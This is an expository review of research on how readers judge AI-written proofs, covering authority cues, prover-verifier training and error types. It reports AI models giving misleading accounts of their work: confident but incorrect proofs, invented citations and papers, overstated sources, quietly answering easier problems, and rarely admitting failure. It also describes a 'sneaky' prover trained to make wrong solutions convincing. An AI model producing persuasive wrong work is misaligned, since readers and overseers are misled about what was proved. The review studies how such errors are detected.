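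| Pólya's proof | not used | 78.7 → 78.7 | not used | not used |

Attaching a famous name to an informal argument raised mathematicians' ratings of it by between 10 and 24 points, but a famous name did not raise their ratings of proofs. In the third experiment, readers were told to judge only by the information in the argument, and the name still raised ratings by more than 11 points.

The evidence about students is weaker. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos report that Gowers's name swayed both groups, but they base this on the groups' combined results. Among students alone, the rise was 4.7 points, which is small enough to be chance. Littlewood's name did not make the picture more persuasive to students, many of whom had already ruled it out because of its format. One student wrote that "trying to prove with a graph is a cardinal sin", and 13 of the 36 students who commented on the picture objected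 that a picture is not a proof, compared with 2 of 35 mathematicians.

Format also affects mathematicians' judgments. In a separate pair of experiments, reported in *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, the same two researchers added a passage describing the image to a visual argument. Both mathematicians and successful undergraduates then found the argument more persuasive. The researchers suggest that people worry less about relying on a picture when words accompany it, although the words may also have helped some readers understand the picture.

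Inglis and Mejia-Ramos explain their results by arguing that an author's name matters only when a reader is still uncertain after reading the argument. Their proofs left little uncertainty, so the name had little effect. They predict, but did not test, that names matter much more to non-experts, who are uncertain about most of what they read, and to experts faced with a proof that is very hard or that they have no time to study. This prediction fits comments from several mathematicians in Weber's study, who said they might check a step for longer before rejecting it if it came from an expert rather than a student.

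Both proofs in the authority experiments were correct, so the results don't show whether a famous name, or the name of a leading AI company, would make people more likely to accept an incorrect proof.

### Why good writing used to be a clue

Readers once had some reason to suspect the mathematics in a badly written proof, because bad writing and bad mathematics tended to come from the same lack of understanding. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasize the wrong things, but "AI has broken that signal."

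Non-experts could probably never use all of that signal. Many people can spot clumsy sentences or careless notation, but only someone who knows which steps are hard can see that a proof dwells on the easy ones. First Proof's referees still found this fault in AI solutions in June 2026, so part of the signal may remain for specialists. However, the referees' complaints don't show that wrong solutions had the fault more often than correct ones.

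Earlier computer programs, by contrast, produced good mathematics that was badly written. Many relied on a mechanical rule called resolution, and Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013), in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*, note that people often found resolution proofs difficult or impossible to follow. They built a program intended to write proofs that read like a mathematician's. It had a fixed list of moves, such as expanding a definition or replacing the goal with a simpler one, and at each stage it made the first move that applied. It then turned the record of its moves into prose. Blog readers tried to guess which write-up was the program's.

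That test measured whether people could recognize the author, so it provides no false acceptance rate. The program worked on elementary problems, and its prose was evidence of sound reasoning because the sentences reported moves that the rules allowed. Ganesalingam and Gowers wrote that it could not have produced human-style output without closely mirroring how mathematicians think. A language model's sentences, however, don't have to report permitted moves, so it can write "since f is continuous, there exists" whether or not the step that follows is valid.

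AI proofs still have recognizable styles. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* and compared their proofs with those in Thomas Heath's English translation. Claude Opus 4.6 proved each proposition three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

The researchers looked mainly at which earlier results each proof cited. They measured overlap as the number of citations two proofs share divided by the number of different citations across both. The average overlap was 0.68 between two Opus proofs of the same proposition and 0.37 between an Opus proof and the human one. About 40% of AI citations went to definitions and other starting assumptions, compared with 13% in the human proofs. The AI systems tended to argue from the foundations where Euclid would cite a theorem he had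 already proved.

The AI models' proofs were longer than Heath's, which average 314 words. GPT-6 Astra's average 375, Opus's 568 and Fable's 702. Length was a poor guide to which model made mistakes. The checks found no errors in the proofs by Fable or GPT-6 Astra, the most and least wordy of the three models, but found 26 errors in 1,395 proofs by Opus. An AI judge did most of this checking, and two human experts reviewed part of the Opus results.

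The difficulty of the theorem was a better warning of errors. Heath's own proofs of the propositions where Opus made errors averaged 755 words, more than twice the usual length. But these are ancient theorems with well-known proofs, so the error rates will not carry over to research mathematics.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, compared models on 382 competition problems. To measure wordiness, they asked an AI model to shorten each solution as much as it could without changing the logic. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions. Most of the measures of style and quality were only weakly related to a model's accuracy. For example, GLM-5 scored low on most of them despite reasonably good accuracy, while Qwen3.5-397B scored better than its low accuracy would suggest. Prompts could make a model's proofs more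 concise or easier to follow, but often with some loss of accuracy.

These comparisons show that a model's style is a poor guide to its accuracy. Because they covered only correct solutions, they can't show whether style separates a model's correct proofs from its wrong ones. The researchers offer only the observation that models often produce "elegant-looking but incorrect proofs" when they fail to solve a problem. They excluded such proofs because including them could have raised weaker models' quality scores. If wrong proofs do often look simpler and more elegant than correct ones, readers who favor elegance would judge correctness less accurately than readers who ignore it.

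### When a shortcut is reasonable

Relying on cues like these can be reasonable, since nobody has time to check everything, and mathematicians don't try to. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that some mathematicians sometimes become highly confident because of examples or someone's authority, and are sometimes not fully convinced by a proof they have read. One mathematician in the authority experiments explained their trust in Gowers by writing that a reputable author would tell readers about any contrary evidence he knew of. That is a fair inference if the author is honest and knows the field well.

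How useful a cue is depends on how much more often it appears in correct proofs than in wrong ones. As an invented example, suppose that half the proofs a reader sees are correct, and that 80% of the correct ones are well written but only 20% of the wrong ones are. A well-written proof then has an 80% chance of being correct. If AI systems instead write nearly everything well, including 95% of the correct proofs and 90% of the wrong ones, that chance falls to 51%, barely above the 50% chance for any proof.

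The reader might not notice the change. If most proofs are correct, trusting good prose will still seem to work, but the reader will accept nine out of ten wrong proofs.

In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, the researchers varied the wording regardless of how likely each answer was to be right. Participants trusted phrases like "I am sure" even though they carried no information about accuracy. The researchers then reanalyzed only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, participants separated right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations. They knew no more than before, but did better because the wording was now informative.

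Cues can also lose their value because people use them. If developers train models on the preferences of raters who like polished and confident answers, the models will learn to write that way whether or not the mathematics is correct.

To test whether visible features still correlate with correctness in AI proofs, researchers would need a large set of these proofs with expert grades. They could then check whether features that anyone can see, such as word count, density of notation and how often the text hedges, predict the grades. They should compare correct and wrong proofs of the same problem by the same model. Otherwise, length might predict errors only because hard problems lead to both longer proofs and more mistakes. If the features predicted the grades no better than chance, they would be useless for judging that model's proofs, though another model or even another prompt might give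 a different result.

A separate experiment would be needed to show how these cues affect readers' judgments. It could present the same proof with and without a planted error, in plain and polished versions, and under different authors' names, to test whether polish or a famous name makes readers more likely to accept a flawed proof. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos's method would suit this well if some wrong proofs were added.

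## Experiments in which people judged AI-written mathematics

The largest experiment in which people judged AI-written mathematics used school word problems, not proofs. For *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues collected 15,983 verdicts from 75 contractors on whether a language model's solutions were correct. In several smaller studies, students read or used AI-written mathematics, including some complete proofs. Most of these studies record what the students or their teachers thought, and don't count the errors that students missed.

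### Forty-five seconds per solution

Each contractor saw a question with a solution and had 45 seconds to mark the solution true or false. The researchers banned scratch paper, calculators and the internet, and told contractors to guess if they ran out of time. One example question asks for the total weight of five animals in a container and gives clues, such as a pink frog weighing 10 pounds less than a yellow snake. The solution reaches the right total, 260 pounds, but states that the pink frog is a green toad. The researchers asked contractors to overlook such language slips and judge the mathematics.

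All the solutions came from versions of one GPT-4-family model. Some came from the starting model, which the researchers had lightly trained on mathematics that included derivations written by people. Others came from a version that they then trained only to get the final answer right, and the rest from a version that they trained to write solutions a much weaker model could check. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would have given about 50% accuracy.

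Contractors reliably told the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were less accurate on solutions from the version trained only for correct answers, and took longer to reach a correct verdict. According to OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these heavily optimized solutions. Their accuracy fell most on questions that the model could not reliably solve, where a reader's check matters most.

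Part of the drop could be due to question difficulty. A more accurate model fails mostly on hard questions, where wrong solutions may be harder to judge. But contractors got better at judging solutions from the version trained for checkability, even though it also became more accurate during training, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

The more likely explanation is what the training rewarded. The model wrote a solution, a program compared its final answer with the known one, and the model earned a reward if they matched. The reward did not depend on whether a person could follow the reasoning. The starting model wrote readably because it had learned from people's derivations, but further training reinforced any habit that made a right answer more likely, even if it made the solution harder to read. The model began solving each question in several ways within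 one solution. The solutions grew longer, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Eventually the solutions reached the maximum length and accuracy dropped sharply.

### Training a model to write for a weaker reader

Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game in training to keep the solutions readable. In this game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker model (the verifier) scores how likely they are to be right. The verifier in the main run had about a thousandth of the prover's initial training compute.

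The researchers wanted the game to produce completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are always right and the verifier always accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it, so its false acceptance rate is zero. The researchers proved that an idealized version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. The proof assumes a prover that could learn to produce any solution, which real models can't, so the researchers aimed only for rough versions of both in the experiment.

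In each round of training, the researchers first trained the verifier on right and wrong solutions to the same problems, so that it would score the right ones higher. They then trained the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role it was rewarded most for right solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that also scored highly. The next verifier was trained on these solutions too, so a trick that had worked on one verifier tended not to work on the next.

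The rule that worked best prioritized convincing the verifier over being right. A solution earned −1 if the verifier scored it no higher than the average for that problem and role. A solution that scored above average gained the difference if it suited the role and lost the same amount if it didn't. A right solution with a below-average score could therefore earn less than a wrong one that scored slightly above average.

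The researchers also tried a rule that put correctness first, but it worked less well. The two roles kept different styles under this rule, and a very small model could tell which role had written a solution. The researchers suspect that the verifier was learning to recognize these styles rather than to find mistakes. If so, it was judging by surface features, much as people do when they can't follow the logic.

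For the solutions from the helpful role, the contractors' accuracy rose from round to round and their time per correct verdict fell. By the end, these solutions were easier to judge than those from a model trained for answers alone, but only about as easy as the starting model's. The trained model did solve substantially more problems than the starting model.

This result is a little surprising because the training involved no human readers. A small language model, the verifier, stood in for them. When the verifier was ten times smaller than the one in the main run, the training became unstable. One resulting model, asked how old a girl's father was, wrote at length about "useful notations" and answered 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds of training. The researchers couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

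In another variant, the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the answer was right. The prover's accuracy fell below 20% against verifiers that had not yet learned to resist this. The verifier was a language model, but Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training models on feedback made their wrong answers more convincing to people, though in tasks other than mathematics.

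### How far the contractors resemble readers of proofs

Most of the contractors could presumably have checked every step with enough time, since the problems need only school arithmetic, but the 45-second limit prevented this. Someone reading a research proof in an unfamiliar field may lack the knowledge to check it, however long they have. In both cases the reader has to decide after checking only part of the argument, but the contractors could use their 45 seconds on whichever step looked suspicious and expect to understand it. The experiment had no version without a time limit, so it can't show how much of the difference between the models would have disappeared if people had read at their own pace.

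The scoring is a bigger problem for applying the results to proofs. The researchers asked contractors to judge the whole solution but counted it as correct if its final answer was correct. A contractor who rejected a solution because of a bad step would have been scored as wrong if the final answer was right. This probably happened rarely, because a wrong step in a school problem usually leads to a wrong answer. But checking a final answer isn't enough to establish that a proof is correct, so the experiment tested an easier task than proof validation.

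The researchers also excluded four contractors whose verdicts were no better than chance. That makes sense when comparing models, because guesses add noise. But it makes the results less useful for estimating how well people in general can judge solutions, because that average should include people who can't do the task. The main measure was overall accuracy, which doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections. Someone deciding whether to trust a solution would mainly want to know the rate of false acceptances.

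The wrong solutions in the main test were ordinary mistakes by a model meant to give correct answers. A separate, smaller pilot used deliberately misleading solutions. Kirchner and colleagues write in their abstract that people became worse at judging misleading solutions as training went on, but that finding rests on the pilot, which they describe as potentially flawed. There is still little measurement of how well people judge AI-written mathematics that is meant to mislead them.

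### What legibility cost, and a way to avoid paying

The model trained for checkability solved fewer problems than the one trained only for right answers. OpenAI reported that its accuracy improved half as much as with answer-only training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as about 60% of problems solved, against 80% with answer-only training. The "legibility tax" in the title refers to this loss. Training for checkability produces a model that gets more problems wrong but whose mistakes are easier to catch, so whether it is worthwhile depends on whether anyone will check the solutions.

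Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write clearly, because their model had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method, then training a second to rewrite the working so that people can follow it.

Kim and Lee built a system of this kind using small open models and school problems. They trained a solver only to get right answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker verifier could check them, while keeping the same answers. Rewriting lowered accuracy on the test problems only from 57.0% to 56.9%. A single model trained in the ordinary game, where it had to solve and explain at once, got 22.3%.

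The gap between 56.9% and 22.3% probably exaggerates the benefit. In the ordinary game, the model had to write its checkable solution without any rough working first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. They observed that the solutions became shorter and more structured when rewritten. Wrong solutions can also be short and structured, though, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could judge the rewritten ones any better.

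A faithful rewrite also keeps the solver's mistakes. About 43% of the rewritten solutions had wrong answers, and the translator had to present those clearly too. The training partly counteracted this by penalizing the translator for making a wrong answer especially convincing to the verifier, but it is unknown how much that penalty would help a human reader.

The rewriting would be harder to supervise for proofs than for school problems. A program can confirm that a rewritten solution to a school problem ends in the same number as the original, but comparing the endings of two proofs doesn't show whether the translator kept the original argument, repaired it or introduced a new gap. Someone would have to read both versions to find out.

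Legibility training also doesn't tell readers whether a particular solution is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes prover-verifier games as mainly a training device, and contrasts them with a method in which a fixed checking program queries the model about each answer at the time of use. Readers without such a program still have to check the solution themselves, though legibility training may make this easier.

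### Students who graded complete proofs

Before the contractor experiment, researchers had asked people to grade complete proofs written by much weaker AI models. For *NaturalProver*, Welleck, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a version of GPT-3 to write short proofs of theorems from ProofWiki, an online collection that volunteers maintain. Fifteen mathematics students at the University of Washington, from undergraduates to PhD students, graded the proofs.

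To help them judge the proofs, the students were given a half-hour training session and saw a human-written reference proof before the model's. If they couldn't understand the theorem or the reference proof, they could skip that theorem. They went through the AI proof one step at a time, marking errors such as an invented theorem or an equation that didn't follow, and then graded the whole proof from 0 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counted as correct. By that standard, 32% of the best system's proofs were correct.

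Even so, the students often disagreed with one another. Their overall agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the agreement that chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more about the broad type of error in a step than about whether the work was correct. A grader who sees that an equation is wrong must still decide whether the mistake invalidates the proof, and the students may have used different standards for this.

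Nobody compared the students' grades with an expert's, so the study provides no false acceptance rate. Students disagreed because they applied different standards or because some of them misjudged proofs, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. In one of Welleck and colleagues' examples, the theorem that an even number plus 5 is odd, the human-written reference proof from ProofWiki contains an error and the model's proof is correct.

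*Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions* (Collins et al., 2024) introduced CheckMate, a platform on which people work on mathematics problems with a chat model and rate its replies. Participants ranged from undergraduates to professors. Ratings for correctness and helpfulness generally rose together, but people sometimes found an incorrect reply helpful, so a high helpfulness rating does not guarantee that the mathematics is correct.

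### Reports from the classroom

Priss's *Using ChatGPT in a Mathematics Homework Exercise* describes an exercise for first-year computing students at Ostfalia University in Germany. Each student had to use ChatGPT to prove a simple statement about sets or numbers, then review three classmates' anonymous submissions. It seemed to Priss that students overlooked more errors than in previous semesters, perhaps because ChatGPT's answers were well worded and confident. Priss also found the answers wordy and complicated, which confused the students somewhat and made errors harder to detect.

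This is a teacher's impression, and the earlier classes make a poor comparison group. Most of the ChatGPT proofs were reasonably good, usually with minor problems. If the earlier students had made cruder mistakes, their reviewers would have caught more of them without being better at reviewing. The explanation about confident wording fits the quiz experiments on tone and length, but Priss didn't test it.

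In *ChatGPT in Geometry Class*, the teacher MrHonner describes giving students a flawed ChatGPT "proof" that the diagonals of a rectangle are equal. Several immediately saw how dangerous it was, and one remarked, "It sounds like it is correct, until you look more closely at it." But MrHonner had picked the examples to make particular points and had asked the class to review them, so the students had good reason to look closely. MrHonner also doesn't report how many students missed the problem.

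Olson and Schwartz (2025), who gave the student talk on whether a ChatGPT label changes judgments of validity, also studied how closely AI-written proofs follow the genre conventions of proofs. The label could change students' opinions without improving their judgment. If it made them more suspicious of everything, they would reject more wrong proofs but also more correct ones.

*Gen AI in Proof-based Math Courses* reports on a 2025 pilot at Indiana University East, using 19 survey responses from 17 students in three courses and four interviews. Many respondents said they regularly found inaccuracies in answers from Microsoft Copilot, the AI tool for the courses. One student said the AI's mistakes were very obvious and different in kind from a person's, and that the work felt more like debugging code than writing a proof.

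These comments show that students caught some errors, but not how many they missed, because students could report only the errors they noticed. The course rules also required students to verify Copilot's work, so anyone who reported skipping this would have been admitting to breaking a rule. Of the 19 responses, 8 came from students who hadn't used AI for the course.

In *From ChatGPT to classroom learning*, Borges, Caridade and colleagues (2026) measured how well students in Portugal did on a calculation rather than a proof. They had 127 first-year business students work in 32 groups on an integral that needed a method they hadn't learned. The students could use ChatGPT, Wolfram Alpha or any other tool they knew, but only 15.6% of the groups produced a correct or mostly correct solution. After a teacher explained the method and ways to check a result, 74.2% of the groups got the same integral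 right or mostly right without any tools.

The first score may have been low because the tools gave bad answers or because the students misunderstood or miscopied good ones, and the scores don't distinguish between these. The observers' notes show some students failing to check. One group found a result complicated but wrote it down because the steps seemed to make sense. Another got different answers from two apps, thought both looked logical and didn't know which to choose.

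That second group could have settled the question by differentiating both answers, since differentiation undoes integration. Proofs usually have no equivalent check. The teacher later taught the students to check by differentiating, but the improvement can't all be attributed to better checking, because the students had also learned the method and were seeing the integral for the second time, and there was no control group.

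Trying the problem first may help students read an AI proof. In *Strategic genAI Use in Proving*, a conference poster, undergraduates who attempted a proof before using AI revised their work more deeply and transferred ideas more flexibly than those who used AI from the start. The poster is about writing proofs, so it doesn't show that these students would catch more errors. But in Selden and Selden's study, the only two students who recognized that Proof (d) proved the converse were the two who had proved the theorem themselves.

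The most advanced students in any of these reports were ten undergraduates who each worked on an open problem in a summer 2026 research program in Duluth, Minnesota. Their mentors, Defant, Hodges and Kravitz (2026), observed in *All Quiet on the AI Front* that language models are often better than people at understanding badly written arguments. An AI reader may therefore call a passage clear when a human reader could not follow it. This is a reason to be cautious about substituting a model for human readers, as Kirchner and colleagues did, although their verifier was much weaker than the models the Duluth students used.

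Defant and colleagues also write that an experienced mathematician might quickly find the gap in an AI-generated proof, while a novice could spend a week checking technical details before reaching the crucial error. The week is an illustration, since they didn't time anyone. This failure is different from the contractors'. The novice reads carefully, has plenty of time and eventually finds the error, but spends most of the week checking correct steps. A reader who gave up after two days would have checked a great deal of correct mathematics and might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the proof was sound.

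## Errors in AI-written proofs and which ones non-experts miss

The type of error in an AI proof affects how long a novice spends looking for it and whether they find it. Anyone who remembers school algebra can catch a wrong sum, but it may take a specialist to notice that a theorem has been used outside its conditions. Experts have described the mistakes they found in AI proofs, while education researchers have counted how many students miss a given mistake in short human-written arguments. The claims below about how well non-experts would detect AI mistakes are therefore inferences from the student studies.

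Readers need different knowledge or skills to catch different kinds of mistakes. To catch a slip in calculation, a reader must know the rules of algebra. To notice that a proof omits a case or proves the converse instead, they must know what a proof of the theorem has to establish. They need a counterexample to refute a false general claim. To catch a wrongly cited theorem, they must know the original and its conditions, and to see that the proof answers a different problem, they must read the question closely.

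### Five thousand graded proofs

Much of what experts have recorded about common mistakes in AI-written proofs comes from *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). It contains 5,062 proofs written by six language models for 1,010 competition problems, about 84% of which are at high-school level. The thirteen judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a reason. A proof passed if it would earn at least five of the usual seven points, so one with a small, easily fixed error could still pass. The judges passed 43% of the proofs. They failed proofs that called a non-obvious step trivial, generalized from a pattern without proving it, or cited a theorem that a quick search couldn't find.

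Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If judges make mistakes independently, each is wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, not because the two applied different standards. Even strong readers therefore missed some errors, although the problems were school-level and often came with an official solution.

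The models were instructed to state clearly when they were unsure of a step or couldn't prove it, but of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 contained an explicit admission that the model couldn't solve the problem. OpenAI's o3 produced 109 of these, and the other five models produced the remaining five. Although an admission of failure was informative, readers could learn almost nothing from the absence of one.

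These figures describe models from 2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and there seems to be no equally large count for newer ones. In February 2026, the mathematicians who run First Proof tested ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on ten of their own research questions. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) includes each problem author's comments on the answers. On a question about graphs, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't answer but offered a correct partial result. Gemini presented a proof that became very vague at the point where it needed to complete the argument.

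By autumn, the known mistakes in leading systems' work were often repairable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a checking tool that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions held after correction. The tool comes from Liu's own research group, and eleven prominent preprints are too few to give an error rate. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of OpenAI's October release to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

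### Slips in calculation

Models in the Open Proof Corpus often reversed an inequality without justification. DeepSeek's R1 did so in a proof about positive numbers a, b and c whose product is 1. The aim is to show that T ≥ 2, where T is the sum of (a + b)/(a + b + 1) and the matching fractions for b and c and for c and a. Let S be the sum of the cube roots of a, b and c. Lightly condensed, the argument goes:

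1. T ≥ 3 − S/3.
2. The average of three positive numbers is at least the cube root of their product. The three cube roots multiply to 1, so S ≥ 3.
3. Therefore T ≥ 3 − 3/3 = 2.

Lines 1 and 2 are correct. Line 1 follows from applying the rule in line 2 to a, b and 1, and likewise to the other pairs. The mistake is in line 3, which replaces S with 3 although S may be larger. A larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller, so 3 − S/3 is at most 2. The argument therefore shows only that T is at least some number no greater than 2, which would still be true if T were 1.9.

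A reader who can't follow the algebra could still find this error by trying numbers. If a = 8, b = 1 and c = 1/8, the cube roots are 2, 1 and 1/2, so S is 3.5 and 3 − S/3 is about 1.83, which is less than 2. But the reader has to test the step itself. The theorem is true, and T is about 2.32 for these numbers, so testing the theorem would only increase the reader's trust in a bad proof.

Dekoninck and colleagues give another example of an error that a reader could catch using only school geometry, for instance by drawing a quick sketch. In a triangle PBD with equal sides PB and PD, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named BD as the base but then treated the angles at P and D as equal, instead of those at B and D.

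Research proofs are harder to check this way. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes AI proofs from early 2026 whose crucial mistake was in the middle of a long, tedious calculation. The article draws on interviews with the mathematicians Daniel Litt and Mohammed Abouzaid. Selden and Selden's students got stuck on bad algebra that didn't matter, even in arguments of a few lines. In a calculation of several pages, a non-expert would probably either skim or focus on the wrong steps.

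According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, OpenAI withdrew three papers from its October release, all because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. The rules for plus and minus are elementary, but a reader of a paper like this has to understand the objects involved to know which sign is right.

### Missing cases and flawed structure

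Some AI proofs cover only a few cases but conclude that the result holds in general. Grok 3 Mini was asked to prove that certain points lie on the inscribed circle of any acute triangle. It noted that the claim holds for an equilateral triangle, checked one other triangle numerically and attributed the discrepancies to rounding errors. It then appealed to "the symmetry of the configuration" and concluded that the claim holds for every acute triangle.

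A careful non-expert has a fair chance of catching this error, because two examples clearly don't cover all triangles. The evidence from students is mixed, though. Weber found that few successful mathematics students accepted a handful of examples as a proof, but more than half of the trainee teachers in Martin and Harel's study did.

Readers have more trouble when an argument covers everything but runs in the wrong direction. For *Students’ Thinking about the Structure of Constructive Existence Proofs*, Vroom and Alzaga Elizondo (2022) interviewed 16 undergraduates who had taken an introductory proof course. Each student judged two short arguments that something exists. Five students judged arguments that a sloping straight line, f(t) = mt + b with m not zero, crosses zero somewhere. The flawed argument supposes that f(t) = 0 and solves for t, getting −b/m. The valid one starts with t =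 −b/m and checks that f(t) = 0. The other eleven students judged arguments with the same two structures for an abstract algebra problem.

The flawed argument shows only that *if* a solution exists, it must be −b/m. The steps also work in reverse here, as Vroom and Alzaga Elizondo acknowledge, so the repair is easy, but in other arguments they may not. Suppose someone wants a number whose square root is −1. Squaring both sides of √x = −1 gives x = 1, but the square root of 1 is 1, so no such number exists.

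Seven of the 16 students (44%) accepted the flawed argument. Four rejected the valid one, and another couldn't decide about it. Only seven judged both correctly. The students probably did better than they would have alone, because the interviewers asked about individual lines and added new lines to draw attention to the structure.

Several students preferred the flawed argument because it showed how to find the solution, while the valid one gave −b/m without explaining where it came from. Most of those who didn't accept the valid argument thought it assumed what it had to prove because it named the solution at the start, but it was the flawed argument that made this mistake.

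More experienced students also miss structural errors. Vroom and Alzaga Elizondo describe interviews in which Weber showed 28 mathematics majors an argument that, like Proof (d), proves the converse. More than half accepted it, and twelve of those gave it top marks for both rigor and how convincing they found it. One student noticed that it started from the conclusion but wasn't sure whether "the formatting matters".

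AI proofs can have this kind of flaw. ChatGPT's lattice proof, for example, assumed the property it was supposed to prove. If readers judge such proofs as they judge the student arguments, around half would accept them. This estimate extrapolates from small samples and much shorter texts, and the assumption would probably be harder to spot in a long AI proof.

### False claims that sound routine

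A proof can have the right structure but rest on a false general claim. The flawed proof in Alcock and Weber's 2005 study was about the square roots of 1, 2, 3 and so on. It showed that each is larger than the one before and concluded that they grow without limit. The conclusion is true, but the proof relies on the unstated assumption that every increasing sequence grows without limit. The sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on is a counterexample, because it keeps increasing but never reaches 1. Only two of the 13 students rejected the proof for a valid reason.

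The same kind of mistake turned up in AI answers to a First Proof question from the mathematician Shmuel Weinberger. They relied on a lemma connecting a map's fixed points, which are the points it doesn't move, with a quantity called the Lefschetz number. Weinberger refuted the lemma with a very simple example, a map that shifts every point on the number line by the same distance. This map has no fixed points, so the lemma requires its Lefschetz number to be 0, but the number as the AI proofs defined it is −1. The example is easy to picture, but a reader would need to know how to compute a Lefschetz number to use it.

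Abouzaid's question was about smoothing a surface made of flat faces that meet along edges and at vertices. One AI answer claimed that the edges and vertices have neighborhoods that don't overlap, which would let the model treat them separately. But every edge ends at a vertex, so any region around the vertex contains part of the edge. A non-expert could see this by drawing it. Abouzaid already knew there had to be a gap, because the argument never checked that the choices made at an edge and at its vertices were compatible. Still, he found the false claim only after reading carefully.

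Abouzaid told Scientific American that AI mistakes in general tempt one to say, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" A person who uses advanced terms correctly has normally mastered the basics, so readers may see no reason to check elementary claims that appear alongside those terms. If AI proofs break this pattern, their elementary claims deserve more suspicion than those in a mathematician's paper. These are also the claims that non-experts are best able to check.

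### Wrong and invented citations

In the Open Proof Corpus, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited problem G8 from the 2004 Olympiad shortlist in more than 15 solutions, usually when it seemed to be stuck. In one solution, to a puzzle about contestants queuing outside a restaurant, the model reached an equation showing only that something equals itself, then turned to "the ISL 2004 G8 solution notes" for an argument. A reader who looked up G8 would find that it is a geometry problem.

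More recent models have invented sources too. When the topologist Andrew Blumberg reviewed answers to his First Proof question, he found citations of lemmas that don't exist in the real paper they named. In one case the model had invented an entire paper and cited it as the source of the result.

Looking up a source can reveal that it was invented, but finding a real source doesn't show that it proves what the AI claims. The answer to Martin Hairer's question was in a note on his own website, with a very short sketch of a proof. ChatGPT quoted the note but said it contained a detailed proof. A non-expert who found the note would see the correct statement by a leading mathematician and might well be satisfied. Scientific American also describes models citing real results as if they were stronger than they are, an error that readers can catch only by closely comparing the model's version with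 the original.

A correctly quoted theorem may still not apply. Some answers to Weinberger's question used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number computed from a shape. Under this rule, a shape that covers another twice over has twice its Euler characteristic. The rule holds for shapes built from finitely many pieces, but the problem involved infinite ones. Weinberger described an infinite example in which both shapes have Euler characteristic 1. A reader who looks up the rule will find it in textbooks and feel reassured, unless they also notice the condition and can tell that the proof violates it.

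None of the student studies measured how readers handle citations, because the arguments they used were too short to need any. It is unknown how often non-experts look up an AI proof's references or what they conclude from them.

### A different problem from the one asked

An AI answer can be correct in every line and still fail because it answers a different question. In First Proof, Paul Nelson asked whether a single function W works for every member of a certain family. Some AI answers built a different W for each member, which is an easier problem that mathematicians already knew how to solve. Some of these answers included a caveat that they solved a weaker problem, and others didn't.

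Lauren Williams asked for a random process with a given long-run behavior, and ruled out any process whose rules used the formula for that behavior. The restriction matters because a standard method can turn any such formula into a process. The best AI answers used that method anyway, sometimes after rewriting the formula in an equivalent form. Other answers replaced the "interpolation Macdonald polynomials" in the question with ordinary Macdonald polynomials, a case that an earlier paper had solved. A non-expert who compared the question with the answer might notice that the word "interpolation" was missing, but wouldn't know whether it mattered.

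*ProofCouncil* (2026) tested a system of AI agents on open problems. In two of the 21 answers that researchers assessed, the system misread the problem and correctly solved an easier one. Five answers were complete solutions.

If a proof changes the problem it was meant to solve, checking every step won't reveal the change, because the steps are valid. The closest parallel among the student results is Proof (d), where few students recognized the change even though the one-line theorem was in front of them.

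### Errors that were not there

Readers looking hard for mistakes sometimes report ones that aren't there. In August 2026, auditors of an OpenAI proof in quantum information objected that one of its conditions was the wrong way round. The proof is about players who play many copies of a game at once. The auditors took the condition to be that the players' average chance of *winning* a remaining game, given that they have won a certain set of games, is above a threshold δ.

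Arguments of this type usually add games to the set one at a time, so that the chance of winning all of them keeps shrinking. A high chance of winning doesn't ensure this, because players who are certain to win every game meet the condition and their chance of winning them all stays at 1. The objection was therefore correct for the formula the auditors had read.

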